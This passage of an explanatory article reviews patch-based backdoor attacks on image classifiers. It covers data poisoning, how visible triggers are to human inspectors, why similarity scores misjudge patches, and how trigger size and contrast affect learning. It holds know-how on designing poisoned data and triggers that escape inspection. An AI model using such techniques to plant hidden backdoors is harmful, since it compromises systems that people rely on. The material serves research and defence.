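# Patch-based backdoor attacks and the conflict between learnable triggers and visual stealth

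## What is a patch backdoor, and what does it mean for one to be stealthy?

A patch backdoor is a hidden behaviour in an image classifier. The classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a particular small pattern, called the trigger, it outputs a label that an attacker chose in advance, called the target label. For example, it might recognise cats, trucks and ships as well as any other classifier, but label them all as birds when a black-and-white square appears in the corner of the picture.

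*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares this with the older kind of software backdoor, in which malicious code lets in anyone who types a secret password. The software works normally for everybody else, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. In an image classifier, the trigger takes the place of the password.

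### How a classifier picks up a hidden rule

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as bird, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually between 0 and 255, so one photograph is 3,072 numbers.

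Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which apply layers of simple arithmetic to an input. Their output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network and slightly adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. The developer then measures accuracy on pictures not used in training.

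With this procedure, the network can use any pattern that reliably appears with the label "bird" as evidence for "bird", even if the pattern has nothing to do with birds. In data poisoning, the attacker exploits this by putting the trigger on some training pictures, giving them the target label and slipping them into the training set. Those pictures may have nothing in common except the trigger, so the network learns to associate the trigger with the label.

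The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning attacks broadly as attacks on the training stage of a machine-learning system. Some badly degrade the model's overall performance, and routine accuracy checks usually catch them. A backdoor passes these checks because it leaves the model's performance on ordinary inputs intact.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack. It targets customers who pay someone else to train a network, or download a trained one, and test only its accuracy. The first demonstration used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and one trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues ran 90 versions of the attack, one for every pairing of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's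 label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They then tested the attack on street signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger.

### Stamping a patch

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, give the stamping of a patch as one line of arithmetic. With p for the pattern, it reads:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

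Here x is the original picture and x′ is the triggered one. The mask m is a grid the same size as the picture, with a 1 wherever the patch goes and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, so the formula keeps the original pixel where the mask is 0 and replaces it with the pattern where the mask is 1.

For example, suppose the bottom right corner of a 32 by 32 picture is plain grey, with every value at 100, and the patch is a 3 by 3 checkerboard of five white pixels (255) and four black ones (0). The mask then holds nine ones and 1,015 zeros. At the very corner, the formula gives (1 − 1) × 100 + 1 × 255 = 255, so the grey pixel turns white. The pixel beside it gets (1 − 1) × 100 + 1 × 0 = 0 and turns black. A grey pixel just outside the patch gets (1 − 0) × 100 + 0 × p = 100 and stays grey. Fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed, but the white ones became 155 levels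 brighter and the black ones 100 levels darker. This difference between the patch and the picture beneath or around it is the patch's contrast.

Three numbers describe how well an attack works. The poisoning rate is the share of training pictures that carry the trigger. It can be very small. Chen and colleagues planted a working backdoor in a face-recognition system with around 50 poisoned pictures in a training set of about 600,000. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on pictures without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that the model assigns to the target label. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch gave a clean accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 94.7% for an unpoisoned model, and an attack success rate of 100%.

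Researchers measure an attack's success in different ways. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) leaves out test pictures that already belong to the target class, while the formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the pictures are birds, a classifier with no backdoor would therefore score about 10% under the survey's formula if the target were "bird". This hardly affects the comparison when an attack succeeds every time, but it matters when the trigger is so weak that the network barely learns it.

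Wrong labels can also expose poisoned pictures. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker stamps pictures of any class and gives them all the target label, so a person checking the data finds, for example, a truck labeled "bird". Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training pictures, then used a classifier trained on only 1,024 clean examples to rank the whole set by how badly each picture fitted its label. A person checking only the 300 worst fits would see about 20 poisoned pictures.

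In clean-label poisoning, every picture carries a label that looks right. An attacker cannot plant a backdoor this way just by stamping the patch on pictures of real birds, because the network can already recognise the birds by their wings and beaks and so learns little about the patch. Turner and colleagues found this ineffective even at 25% poisoning. They then subtly altered the birds to make them harder to recognise, which made the patch the easier clue to learn.

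### Patches and global triggers

A patch trigger stays inside a small region and usually replaces what was there. Global triggers spread over the whole picture, and they come in several forms:

- Blending mixes a second picture faintly into the first, as Chen and colleagues did; the mask gives way to a single transparency setting for every pixel.
- Noise makes small changes to a great many pixels, as with the slight perturbation spread through the image in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019).
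- Filters recolour the whole picture; Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, included the Instagram filter Nashville among the triggers they tested.
- Warping bends the picture slightly without adding anything to it, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, chose because people readily spot a part that does not belong but are bad at noticing small geometric distortions.

### What "stealthy" can mean

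Chen and colleagues wanted a trigger that people would hardly notice even when examining the poisoned pictures, since a person who notices it may discard the picture. Most later work shares that aim, but how hard a trigger is to notice depends on what the person can compare the picture with.

Liu and colleagues define stealth differently depending on whether the person inspecting a picture has the original. Someone who has the original data can compare the two pictures, so the trigger must be invisible, meaning that the person can see no difference. Someone without the original can only judge whether the picture looks normal, which Liu and colleagues call visual benignness. Invisibility is the harder standard for an attacker to meet. A triggered picture that nobody can tell from a normal-looking original also looks normal, but a picture can look normal and still differ visibly from its original.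 For example, the colour change made by a photo filter is obvious beside the original, but on its own the filtered picture looks like something a person might post online.

Both are forms of visual stealth, and researchers test them by asking people to judge pictures. The detection rate is the share of judgements in which people call a triggered picture altered or suspicious.

"Stealthy" can also mean that a backdoor leaves few traces inside the model, either in its weights or in how it represents triggered pictures internally. Tajalli and colleagues call such measurable traces footprints, and they count the change to the picture itself as another. Readers learn little from a claim that an attack is stealthy unless they know which kind of footprint is meant.

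### Measuring the change to a picture

Asking people is slow, so many papers report a numerical distance between the original picture and the triggered one. Six measures come up repeatedly. The figures here are for the checkerboard on grey.

- l0 is the share of pixels that changed: 9 of 1,024, or 0.9%.
- l-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value: 155 levels out of a possible 255.
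- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes over the whole picture: about 156.
- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the same error on a logarithmic scale, 10 × log10(255² / MSE), on which higher means closer to the original: about 26 decibels.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical pictures.
- LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, is the distance between a neural network's internal responses to the two pictures, and equals 0 for identical ones. (The "patch" in its name has nothing to do with patch triggers.)

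These measures can differ sharply on patches. Suppose the attacker brightened half the pixels by 12 levels and the other half by 13 instead of stamping the checkerboard. The mean squared error would again be about 156 and the PSNR would match, but l0 would jump from 0.9% to 100% and l-infinity would fall from 155 to 13. Mean squared error and PSNR, two of the most common measures, therefore cannot distinguish a picture with a checkerboard in its corner from one that is slightly brighter all over.

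The same thing happens with real attacks. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, patch triggers changed 6% of the pixels on average, while global noise changed nearly all of them, but the largest single change was about fifteen times bigger for patches. By PSNR, a BadNets-patched image is closer to the original than a blended one, both in their data (25 decibels against 20) and in Tajalli and colleagues' on CIFAR-10 (26 against 21). By LPIPS, Liu and colleagues found the blended image closer to the original, while Tajalli and colleagues found the patched one closer.

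So we can't tell from these numbers whether patches are easy to see. All six also require the original picture, as the side-by-side comparison does, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a picture looks normal by itself.

### The claim that patches cannot hide

Liu and colleagues concluded from a large study with human judges that patches are generally the least stealthy triggers. They argue that a patch needs "reasonable size and salient visual features" before a network will learn it as a robust feature, meaning a pattern it recognises reliably across different pictures and small disturbances. Those same properties make the patch noticeable to people. They made an exception for tiny patches on large images.

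Liu and colleagues directly measured that people notice patches more often than other triggers, but the claim that patches have to be noticeable is an inference. They generally took each attack at its published settings and measured the pictures and people's reactions to them. They did not shrink or fade a patch step by step and retrain a network each time to find when it stops learning the trigger. The published patches might be conspicuous because nothing subtler works, or because their designers had little reason to try anything subtler.

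The single-pixel trigger in *BadNets* casts doubt on the simple argument that a patch must be large and conspicuous to be learned. The network learned the trigger almost perfectly, even though it covered only one of the image's 784 pixels. But Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary digit image, so a bright pixel there stood out sharply and never appeared by accident. Perhaps a patch can be very small if it has enough contrast, in which case size and contrast are separate requirements that an attacker could trade against each other.

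## How often do people notice patch triggers?

Liu and colleagues showed people altered pictures in a study presented at ESORICS, a computer security conference, in 2022. People noticed the patches about 90% of the time, and the claim that patches are generally the least stealthy triggers comes from this study. The researchers ran it because papers on attacks routinely describe the altered pictures as hard to notice, but very few researchers had tested this on people.

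Liu and colleagues rebuilt 20 published attacks in 23 versions and applied each one to six datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs), the much larger photographs of ImageNet, and three collections of digits. Thirteen of the versions were backdoors. The other ten were evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and makes a small change to one particular picture so that an ordinary classifier mislabels it. Most evasion attacks add faint noise. Where an attack needed a limit, they let it change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Evasion attacks are a useful comparison for backdoors because their noise only has to fool an existing network, without any network having to learn it.

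Five of the backdoor versions used patches. The BadNets and TrojanNet patches were both black-and-white squares of 4 by 4 pixels. The TrojanNet attack adds a small extra network to the victim's model. Another patch was a picture of a mug. The last two, a square and a watermark, came from TrojanNN, an attack that computes the patch's pixels to strongly activate chosen units inside the network.

### Three kinds of inspector

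The judges were senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions, chosen to resemble the administrators and users of real systems. Over six weeks, Liu and colleagues collected 1,526 questionnaires of about 20 items each, or 30,369 judgements in all.

The questionnaires came in three forms, each with roughly a third of the responses. In the first, students saw pairs of pictures, an original and its altered version, and said whether the two looked identical. One pair in ten really was identical, as a check on the answers. This form represents the owner of a dataset, who can compare any doubtful picture with its original. In the second, students saw three clean pictures from a dataset, then marked 20 others from it as benign or suspicious. This represents someone who knows what the data normally look like but no longer has the originals. The third form left out the clean pictures,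 to represent someone who has downloaded a finished model and never seen its data.

The table gives the share of pictures that the students called different or suspicious. "Global transformations" are the bolder changes to a whole picture, such as blending, photo filters and warping. Some entries are ranges because Liu and colleagues give only a range in their text.

| | Original alongside | Three clean samples | No reference |
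|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN square | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| All five patches | 92.7% | 89.0% | 89–92% |
| Global-noise backdoors | 70–80% | 70–80% | 70–80% |
| Global transformations | 72.9% | about 50% | 53.7% |
| Noise-based evasion attacks | 62.0% | 49.4% | 54–61% |
| WaNet warping | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| All attacks | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Clean pictures | 5.23% | 12.46% | 23.70% |

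Without the original image for comparison, the detection rate fell by less than four points for patches but by more than twenty for global transformations. A filtered or slightly warped photo can pass for a normal picture on its own, but a black-and-white square in the corner of a bird photograph still looks odd. These patches therefore failed both of Liu and colleagues' standards, invisibility and visual benignness.

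Students missed WaNet's warping most of the time in all three forms, so they weren't flagging everything. WaNet is also a working backdoor, so a network can learn a trigger that most people miss, although this trigger is a warp rather than a patch.

The noise-based backdoors did worse than the noise-based evasion attacks, by roughly ten to thirty points. Their noise was mostly stronger. Two of the three backdoors had a mean squared error above 110, while all nine evasion attacks stayed below 66. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network having to learn the noise, and they explain the visibility of patches the same way.

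### Setting detections against false alarms

The detection rates mean little without the false alarm rates in the bottom row of the table, because a student who marked every picture as suspicious would have caught every patch. When comparing pictures side by side, the students called 5.23% of identical pairs different. Liu and colleagues regard that as ordinary human error, since studies of labelled datasets find mistakes at similar rates. The students flagged 12.46% of clean pictures when they had three clean samples for reference, and 23.70% when they had none.

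Some clean pictures look tampered with. The MNIST-M dataset consists of handwritten digits pasted onto pieces of colour photographs. The students flagged 30.3% of its clean pictures when they had samples for reference and 48.8% when they did not. They flagged less than 5.5% of clean ImageNet pictures in every version of the questionnaire.

Subtracting the rate for clean pictures hardly changes the result for patches. With samples, students flagged 89.0% of patched pictures and 12.46% of clean ones, a gap of more than 76 points. They flagged 17.8% of WaNet pictures, only about five points above the rate for clean ones, which makes WaNet almost invisible.

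Liu and colleagues found that students without reference samples caught more altered pictures than students with them, 67.9% against 62.2%, and they take this to refute the idea that attacks go unnoticed by people who don't know the dataset. But the students without samples were more suspicious in general, and also flagged nearly twice as many clean pictures. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate leaves 49.7 points for the students with samples and 44.2 for those without. By this measure, the students without samples were slightly worse at telling altered pictures from clean ones.

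False alarms are a practical problem for an auditor because poisoned pictures are usually rare. Suppose someone checks 10,000 training pictures, of which 100 carry a patch, and performs like the students who had samples. At those students' median pace of 66 seconds for 20 pictures, the job would take about nine hours. The auditor would flag 89 of the poisoned pictures and about 1,230 of the clean ones, so fewer than 7% of the flagged pictures would be poisoned. But the 89 poisoned pictures all contain the same small square, while the clean ones share no particular feature, so a second look through the flagged pictures would probably reveal the attack.

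### How far the result reaches

The students knew to look for something, because the questionnaires asked whether two pictures differed or whether a picture was suspicious. In the side-by-side form, nine pairs out of ten did differ. The detection rates are therefore best read as what people can notice when asked to look. Someone scrolling through a training set for another reason would presumably notice less, and even a real auditor may grow careless after the first thousand clean pictures. Still, the students looked only briefly, with a median time of 91 seconds for 20 pairs, or about 4.5 seconds a pair.

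A more serious limit is that there were only five patches, two of them black-and-white squares of the same size. The two TrojanNN patches, which students caught 98.9% and 98.7% of the time in side-by-side comparisons, raised the average. If the category average weights all five equally, the other three averaged a little under 89%. None of the five came from a search for the least visible patch that still works, so their detection rates don't set a lower limit for patches in general. The averages also combine small and large pictures, which matters most for the tiniest patches, and the students saw the small pictures at four times their original size.

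A trigger's visibility also depends on its surroundings. Liu and colleagues found that crowded photographs hid noise better, while almost any attack stood out on simple digits against a clean background. Vision researchers call this effect masking. In *Perceptual Image Quality Assessment through Spectral Analysis of Error Representations*, Temel and AlRegib (2018) describe it as the drop in a signal's visibility when other signals are present, so a plain blue sky would not mask a patch in its corner.

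The 30-point gap between patches and noise-based evasion attacks is far too large to be due to sampling error. If the questionnaires drew on the 23 versions evenly, each version received close to 400 judgements in each form, and the patches together received nearly 2,000. The sampling error on the patch average would then be a point or two, perhaps somewhat more because each student supplied 20 of the judgements.

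It is unknown whether people without a computing background would do as well. Liu and colleagues tried to find out through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They paid for 200 side-by-side questionnaires at 50 cents each and accepted only workers with approval rates above 95%. Each questionnaire contained two pairs of identical pictures and two pairs of completely different ones. The workers called about half of each kind "different", which is what random guessing would produce, and Liu and colleagues abandoned the trial. The results therefore don't show how visible patches are to the public, but they do suggest that a company could get no useful screening of its training data from low-paid crowd workers.

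### Smaller tests, and a different ranking

When Nguyen and Tran introduced WaNet, they tested whether people could spot images with triggers. For each of five kinds of trigger, they took 25 traffic signs from GTSRB, made a triggered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals to get 50 pictures. They explained to 40 people how the attack worked and what its traces looked like, then asked them to judge whether each picture was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers for each trigger.

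The participants mistook 8.7% of the patched signs for genuine ones and caught the other 91.3%. This detection rate is very close to Liu and colleagues' figures, although it comes from a different group of people, a single dataset and a much smaller sample. The participants also wrongly rejected 6.1% of the clean signs.

The ranking was different, though. Three of the global triggers were easier to spot than the patch. People caught 98.6% of the signs with a second picture blended in, 97.3% of those with faint stripes and 97.7% of those with an artificial reflection. Only WaNet was harder to spot than the patch, and people caught 61.4% of its signs.

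In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers that tell real faces from computer-generated ones. Their patch was a white 20-by-20-pixel square in the bottom right corner of the image. Twenty-two participants marked 61.4% of the patched faces as poisoned. They also marked 100% of the blended faces, 88.6% of the faces with a hidden noise pattern and 77.3% of the striped faces, but only 2.3% of the clean faces.

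Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran another comparison in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. They explained to 40 participants how the attacks work, then gave them ten poisoned and ten clean pictures for each attack. They didn't include a patch, but they repeated three of the other triggers.

| Triggered pictures that people caught | Nguyen and Tran | Wang and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
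|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.3% | not tested | 61.4% |
| Blended picture | 98.6% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Stripes | 97.3% | 99.0% | 77.3% |
| WaNet warping | 61.4% | 57.7% | 6.8% |

The figures from Han and colleagues are the least certain. All their percentages are whole multiples of one forty-fourth, which is consistent with 22 people judging two pictures for each attack. If so, the patch result is 27 out of 44, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 74%. Even the top of that range is well below 89%. Perhaps people judging portraits look at the face and pay less attention to the corners, but the test wasn't designed to show why the rate was lower.

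Patches were the least stealthy category of trigger on average in Liu and colleagues' study, where the global transformations included WaNet and a photo filter that most students accepted when they couldn't see the original. But not every global trigger is stealthier than a patch. A cartoon blended over a face, at one part cartoon to nine parts face, was more obvious than a white square in the corner. In every test that included both patches and warping, people caught the patch much more often.

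The tests also differ in what people knew beforehand. Nguyen and Tran's participants had learned what warping does, and they caught it 61.4% of the time. The images they caught most often included a round sign that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly bent edge. Wang and colleagues' participants, who also had instructions, caught 57.7%. Liu and colleagues' students caught between 17.8% and 32.6%. Detection rates for the patch were similar, at 91.3% in Nguyen and Tran's test and 89% to 93% in Liu and colleagues'. People seem to need no instruction to spot a patch, but the tests used different pictures, so this evidence is only suggestive.

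No later study appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' comparison on a similar scale. The newest human test, in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), has a better design in one respect. Each of 20 briefed participants had to pick the single poisoned picture from groups of five, so a general tendency to be suspicious couldn't raise the score. They picked wrongly about 80% of the time, no better than chance. But the trigger was global, and the test had no patch trigger for comparison. Tajalli and colleagues still describe BadNets pictures as easy to spot by inspection, and the human evidence for that remains mostly the work of Liu and colleagues and of Nguyen and Tran.

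### Why similarity scores misjudge patches

Liu and colleagues also checked whether similarity measures can replace human judges. For each attack, they computed 24 measures on 1,000 altered pictures per dataset and compared the scores with the students' answers.

Patches can score well on image-similarity measures and still be easy to see, because they change few pixels but change them a lot. The BadNets square altered about 1.5% of the pixels, but its largest single change was more than twenty times that of a typical noise-based evasion attack. Its SSIM was 0.953, the same as that of AutoPGD, a noise-based evasion attack, and better than the 0.928 of FGSM, a simpler one. Of all 23 versions, the BadNets square had the second-smallest average absolute change per pixel and was the closest to the original by visual information fidelity. Yet students who had the original alongside spotted patches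 92.7% of the time, compared with 62.0% for noise-based evasion attacks.

SSIM compares small regions of the two pictures one at a time and then averages the results over the whole image, as *R-LPIPS* (2023) explains. A plain average lets undamaged areas offset the damage, whereas people give severe damage far more weight than the undamaged areas around it, as Ziaei Nafchi, Shahkolaei and colleagues (2016) point out in *Mean Deviation Similarity Index*.

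An average SSIM score can stay high even when a patch is easy to see. As a simplified example, suppose a picture of 32 by 32 pixels is divided into 16 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and each block gets a similarity score. (Real SSIM uses overlapping regions, but the arithmetic is much the same.) If a patch ruins one corner block, which scores 0, and the other fifteen score 1, the average is 15/16, or about 0.94. Faint noise that lowers every block to 0.94 gives the same average, but a person would see the ruined corner at once and might well miss the noise. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 784 such blocks, one ruined block would leave the average at about 0.999.

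Published scores show the same pattern. *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) reports an SSIM of 0.983 for BadNets on CIFAR-10 and 0.999 on traffic signs. In *BEAGLE* (2023), traffic signs with a BadNets patch score 0.94, the same as signs with a trigger labelled "Invisible".

PSNR separates that last pair by about ten decibels. It is also based on an average, but of squared changes, which gives large changes extra weight. One pixel that changes by 100 levels adds as much to the total as 100 pixels that change by 10. This is why, in Liu and colleagues' data, the BadNets square scores worse than every noise-based evasion attack on PSNR (25 decibels against 30 to 44) but as well as many of them on SSIM.

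Ziaei Nafchi and colleagues proposed measuring how unevenly the damage spreads. The simplest version is the average distance of the block scores from their mean. This is about 0.12 for the picture with one ruined block and zero for the picture with even noise, so the two no longer get the same score. Real noise never damages every block equally, so its score would be above zero. Liu and colleagues' 24 measures did not include this one.

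Liu and colleagues used the Spearman correlation to measure how closely each score's ranking of the attacks matched their ranking by how often people caught them. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For scores like PSNR, where higher means more similar, a negative correlation is the desired result, and the correlations below omit its minus sign.

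With the original alongside, the measures performed well. PSNR and the spectral angle mapper (SAM), a measure of colour difference, both reached 0.82. Eleven of the 24 measures scored above 0.7, including SSIM at 0.77. Researchers often prefer SSIM to the older PSNR because it usually agrees better with people's ratings of picture quality, but PSNR scored slightly higher here.

The agreement weakened once the students could no longer see the original, which makes sense because these scores measure distance from it. LPIPS was the best measure in both cases, at 0.64 with clean samples and 0.59 with no reference. PSNR fell to 0.59 and then 0.48.

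The share of changed pixels correlated weakly and slightly negatively with detection in all three forms (−0.16, −0.35 and −0.30), so people were, if anything, more likely to notice attacks that changed fewer pixels. Liu and colleagues nevertheless list a small altered region among the things that help an attack escape notice. That advice fits their results for tiny patches on ImageNet better than it fits the 23 versions as a whole.

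Among noise-based attacks alone, the scores worked well even without the original, with correlations of 0.80 for PSNR and 0.81 for LPIPS when students had clean samples. The correlations were weak for the other groups of attacks. There were only five patch versions, and most were near the top of the scale, so there was little ranking for any score to predict.

Research on picture quality fits this pattern. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) describes one of the field's standard test collections, which contains 3,000 damaged versions of 25 pictures, along with people's ratings of them. The 24 kinds of damage include blocks of local distortion, which are the closest to a patch. Using an earlier edition of the collection, *Color image quality assessment measure using multivariate generalized Gaussian distribution* (2014) reports that MSSIM, a relative of SSIM, had a correlation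 of 0.76 with people's ratings of such blocks, against 0.62 for PSNR. This suggests that scores like SSIM do not ignore small, strong changes, although the result compares blocks only with other blocks. Ziaei Nafchi and colleagues say that averaged scores do well within one kind of damage but can go wrong when they compare different kinds, as they must when a paper compares its own faint trigger with a BadNets patch. People rating quality are also judging how good a picture looks, not checking whether someone has tampered with it.

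Liu and colleagues concluded that numerical scores can replace a human test only when the trigger is global noise. Researchers still use the scores for other kinds of trigger. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) bases its claim of superior stealth on PSNR and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares pictures at several scales. It calls the BadNets patch obvious and its own trigger imperceptible, though their MS-SSIM scores differ by as little as 0.03 in its results.

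## Why must a patch be large or high in contrast for a network to learn it?

Liu and colleagues argue that patches are visible because of what a network needs in order to learn them. To judge that explanation, we need to look more closely at what training does with a poisoned picture.

### How training ties the patch to the label

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. A common version is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a picture's assigned label. If the network gives a truck labelled "bird" a 1% chance of being a bird, the loss on that picture is 4.6. At 99%, the loss would be 0.01. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

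Suppose an attacker stamps a patch on 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 and labels all 500 "bird". The network could lower its loss by memorising these trucks, ships and cats one by one, or it could lower the loss on all of them at once by responding to the patch, the one thing they all share.

During training, each poisoned picture pushes the weights towards responding to everything in it. The pushes from the patch all point the same way and add up, while those from the trucks, ships and cats point in different directions and largely cancel. If every push has size 1 and the pushes from the contents are in random directions, the 500 pictures' pushes add up to 500 for the patch but only about 22 (the square root of 500) for the contents. Real pictures have more in common than this, so their pushes cancel less completely, but the patch still has a large advantage.

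Training on the other 49,500 pictures, which are clean, does not weaken the patch detector as long as it does not respond to them. A detector that did respond would raise the loss on many of them, and training would weaken it, so clean accuracy hardly falls.

### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

Gu and colleagues looked for such detectors inside their backdoored networks. These were convolutional networks, whose layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter responds to one kind of pattern. In the digit classifiers, some filters in the first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger.

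The traffic-sign classifiers had no such filters in the first layer. In the last convolutional layer, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons responded about the same with or without it. They suggest the network built its detector over several layers because the signs, and the stickers on them, appeared at many sizes and angles.

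They then strengthened these neurons by multiplying their incoming weights, and retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. Without the strengthening, the classifier was right on 61.6% of the signs with a trigger. Multiplying the weights by 100 reduced this to 30.8%, so the neurons do help cause the errors. It also reduced accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 59.4%, which suggests that the neurons were somewhat active even without the trigger.

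### Trading size against contrast

A simple model, with numbers chosen for convenience, illustrates what a patch needs for a detector to pick it out. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each pixel varies randomly from picture to picture with standard deviation s, independently of its neighbours. The trigger is a square of k by k pixels that shifts the value of each pixel it covers by c, the trigger's contrast.

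The best detector in this model is a matched filter, which adds up the pixels in the square after weighting each one by the pattern it is looking for. The patch contributes c at each of k² pixels, or k²c in total. The random variation partly cancels, so its total has a standard deviation of only ks. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore:

k²c / ks = kc / s

With s at 0.25, a 4 by 4 patch with a contrast of 0.8 has a ratio of 4 × 0.8 / 0.25 = 12.8. If the contrast drops to 8 levels out of 255, or about 0.03, the ratio falls to 0.5. If the same faint change covers a whole 224 by 224 pixel picture, the ratio is 28.

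Suppose the detector responds whenever its total is more than halfway to the value the patch would produce. At a ratio of 12.8, it almost never makes a mistake. At 0.5, it responds to about 60% of pictures with the patch and 40% of those without. In the CIFAR-10 example, it would then detect about 300 of the 500 poisoned pictures and respond wrongly to nearly 20,000 clean ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss most of the poisoned pictures. Either way, the detector would do little to reduce the training loss, so training is unlikely to keep it.

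A ratio of 5 would reduce false alarms to about 0.6%. This table gives the contrast that squares of different sizes need to reach that ratio.

| Side of the square, in pixels | Contrast needed, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 319 (impossible) |
| 2 | 159 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 8 | 40 |
| 32 | 10 |
| 224 | 1.4 |

A trigger therefore needs high contrast if it is small and a large area if it is faint. Under the model, this is also why a single bright pixel worked on handwritten digits, because s was practically zero in that always-dark corner and the ratio was very large. How much contrast a patch needs depends on how much the pictures normally vary at that spot.

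The model adds the patch to the pixels beneath it, whereas a real patch replaces them. It also takes the filter as given, but a real network has to learn it from examples. Its least realistic assumption is that neighbouring pixels vary independently.

### Why sharp edges help

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be bright or dark together, as in a patch of blue sky. Suppose two neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean that they always vary together, and s is again 0.25. A flat trigger raises both by 0.1. When the detector adds the two pixels, their natural variations also add up, and the ratio is only 0.41. Another trigger raises one pixel by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. Subtracting one pixel from the other now preserves the trigger but cancels most of the natural variation, and the ratio rises to 1.79. The second trigger is more than four times as distinct as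 the first, although it changes each pixel by the same amount.

A checkerboard has this kind of jump between every pair of neighbouring pixels. A flat 4 by 4 square in the corner of an image has only eight jumps, along the two sides where it meets the rest of the image, while a 4 by 4 checkerboard has 24 more inside it.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) formalised this idea in *Checkerboard*. They scored each pattern by how far it shifts pictures relative to the natural variation in that direction. Assuming that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, they proved that a checkerboard of single pixels gets the highest possible score. They tested faint patterns that covered whole CIFAR-10 pictures and changed each pixel value by at most 10 levels. The attack success rate was 95.7% for the single-pixel checkerboard, 33.9% for a checkerboard of 2 by 2 blocks and 0.6% for random noise.

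The score predicts which pattern will succeed most often better than it ranks the others. Vertical stripes, horizontal stripes, 2 by 2 blocks and randomly scattered light and dark pixels all get nearly the same score, because about half of the neighbouring pixels in each differ, but their success rates were 84.0%, 58.4%, 33.9% and 4.2%. Perhaps regular patterns do better because one small filter can recognise them anywhere in the picture. Colour also matters. Yang and colleagues computed a pattern from the CIFAR-10 pictures that could change red, green and blue separately, and it succeeded only 10.2% of the time. A pattern that had to change all three equally succeeded 93.5% of the time. So a network does not learn every statistically distinctive pattern equally well. These triggers were not patches, and nobody has shown that the same ranking holds for a small square.

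### Theories of trigger strength

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies how strong a trigger has to be when the attacker adds the same one to every poisoned example. The paper measures strength as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input. For a k by k patch with contrast c, this is kc, the same product as in the matched filter. An attack counts as successful if, as the training data grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered examples shrinks as fast as the error on clean examples of a model trained only on clean data.

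For data that follow a bell curve in every direction, they proved that the required strength grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training examples. Going from 50,000 examples to 5 million raises it by only about 19%. The best direction for the trigger is the one in which clean data vary least. If clean data never vary in some direction, any trigger in that direction succeeds, however weak. The dark corner of the digit images is such a case. Wang, Kundu and colleagues argue that image data often come close to having such a direction, which would explain why invisible triggers can work.

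They conclude that a stronger trigger makes a better attack, and in their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, BadNets patches with higher pixel values worked better. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. When they kept the trigger's strength fixed in the test images and increased it only in training, the attack success rate first rose and then fell. They proved this for simpler classifiers and observed it in ResNet-18, a standard neural network, with a 2 by 2 pixel trigger in the corner and 5% poisoning.

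The explanation is that a very strong training trigger makes the poisoned pictures too easy. The network needs only a small weight on the trigger to classify them as the attacker wants, and after that they contribute almost nothing to the loss. A weaker trigger at test time, multiplied by that small weight, is not enough to change the answer. In one of their models, the weight on the trigger is approximately:

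Aα / (B + Cα²)

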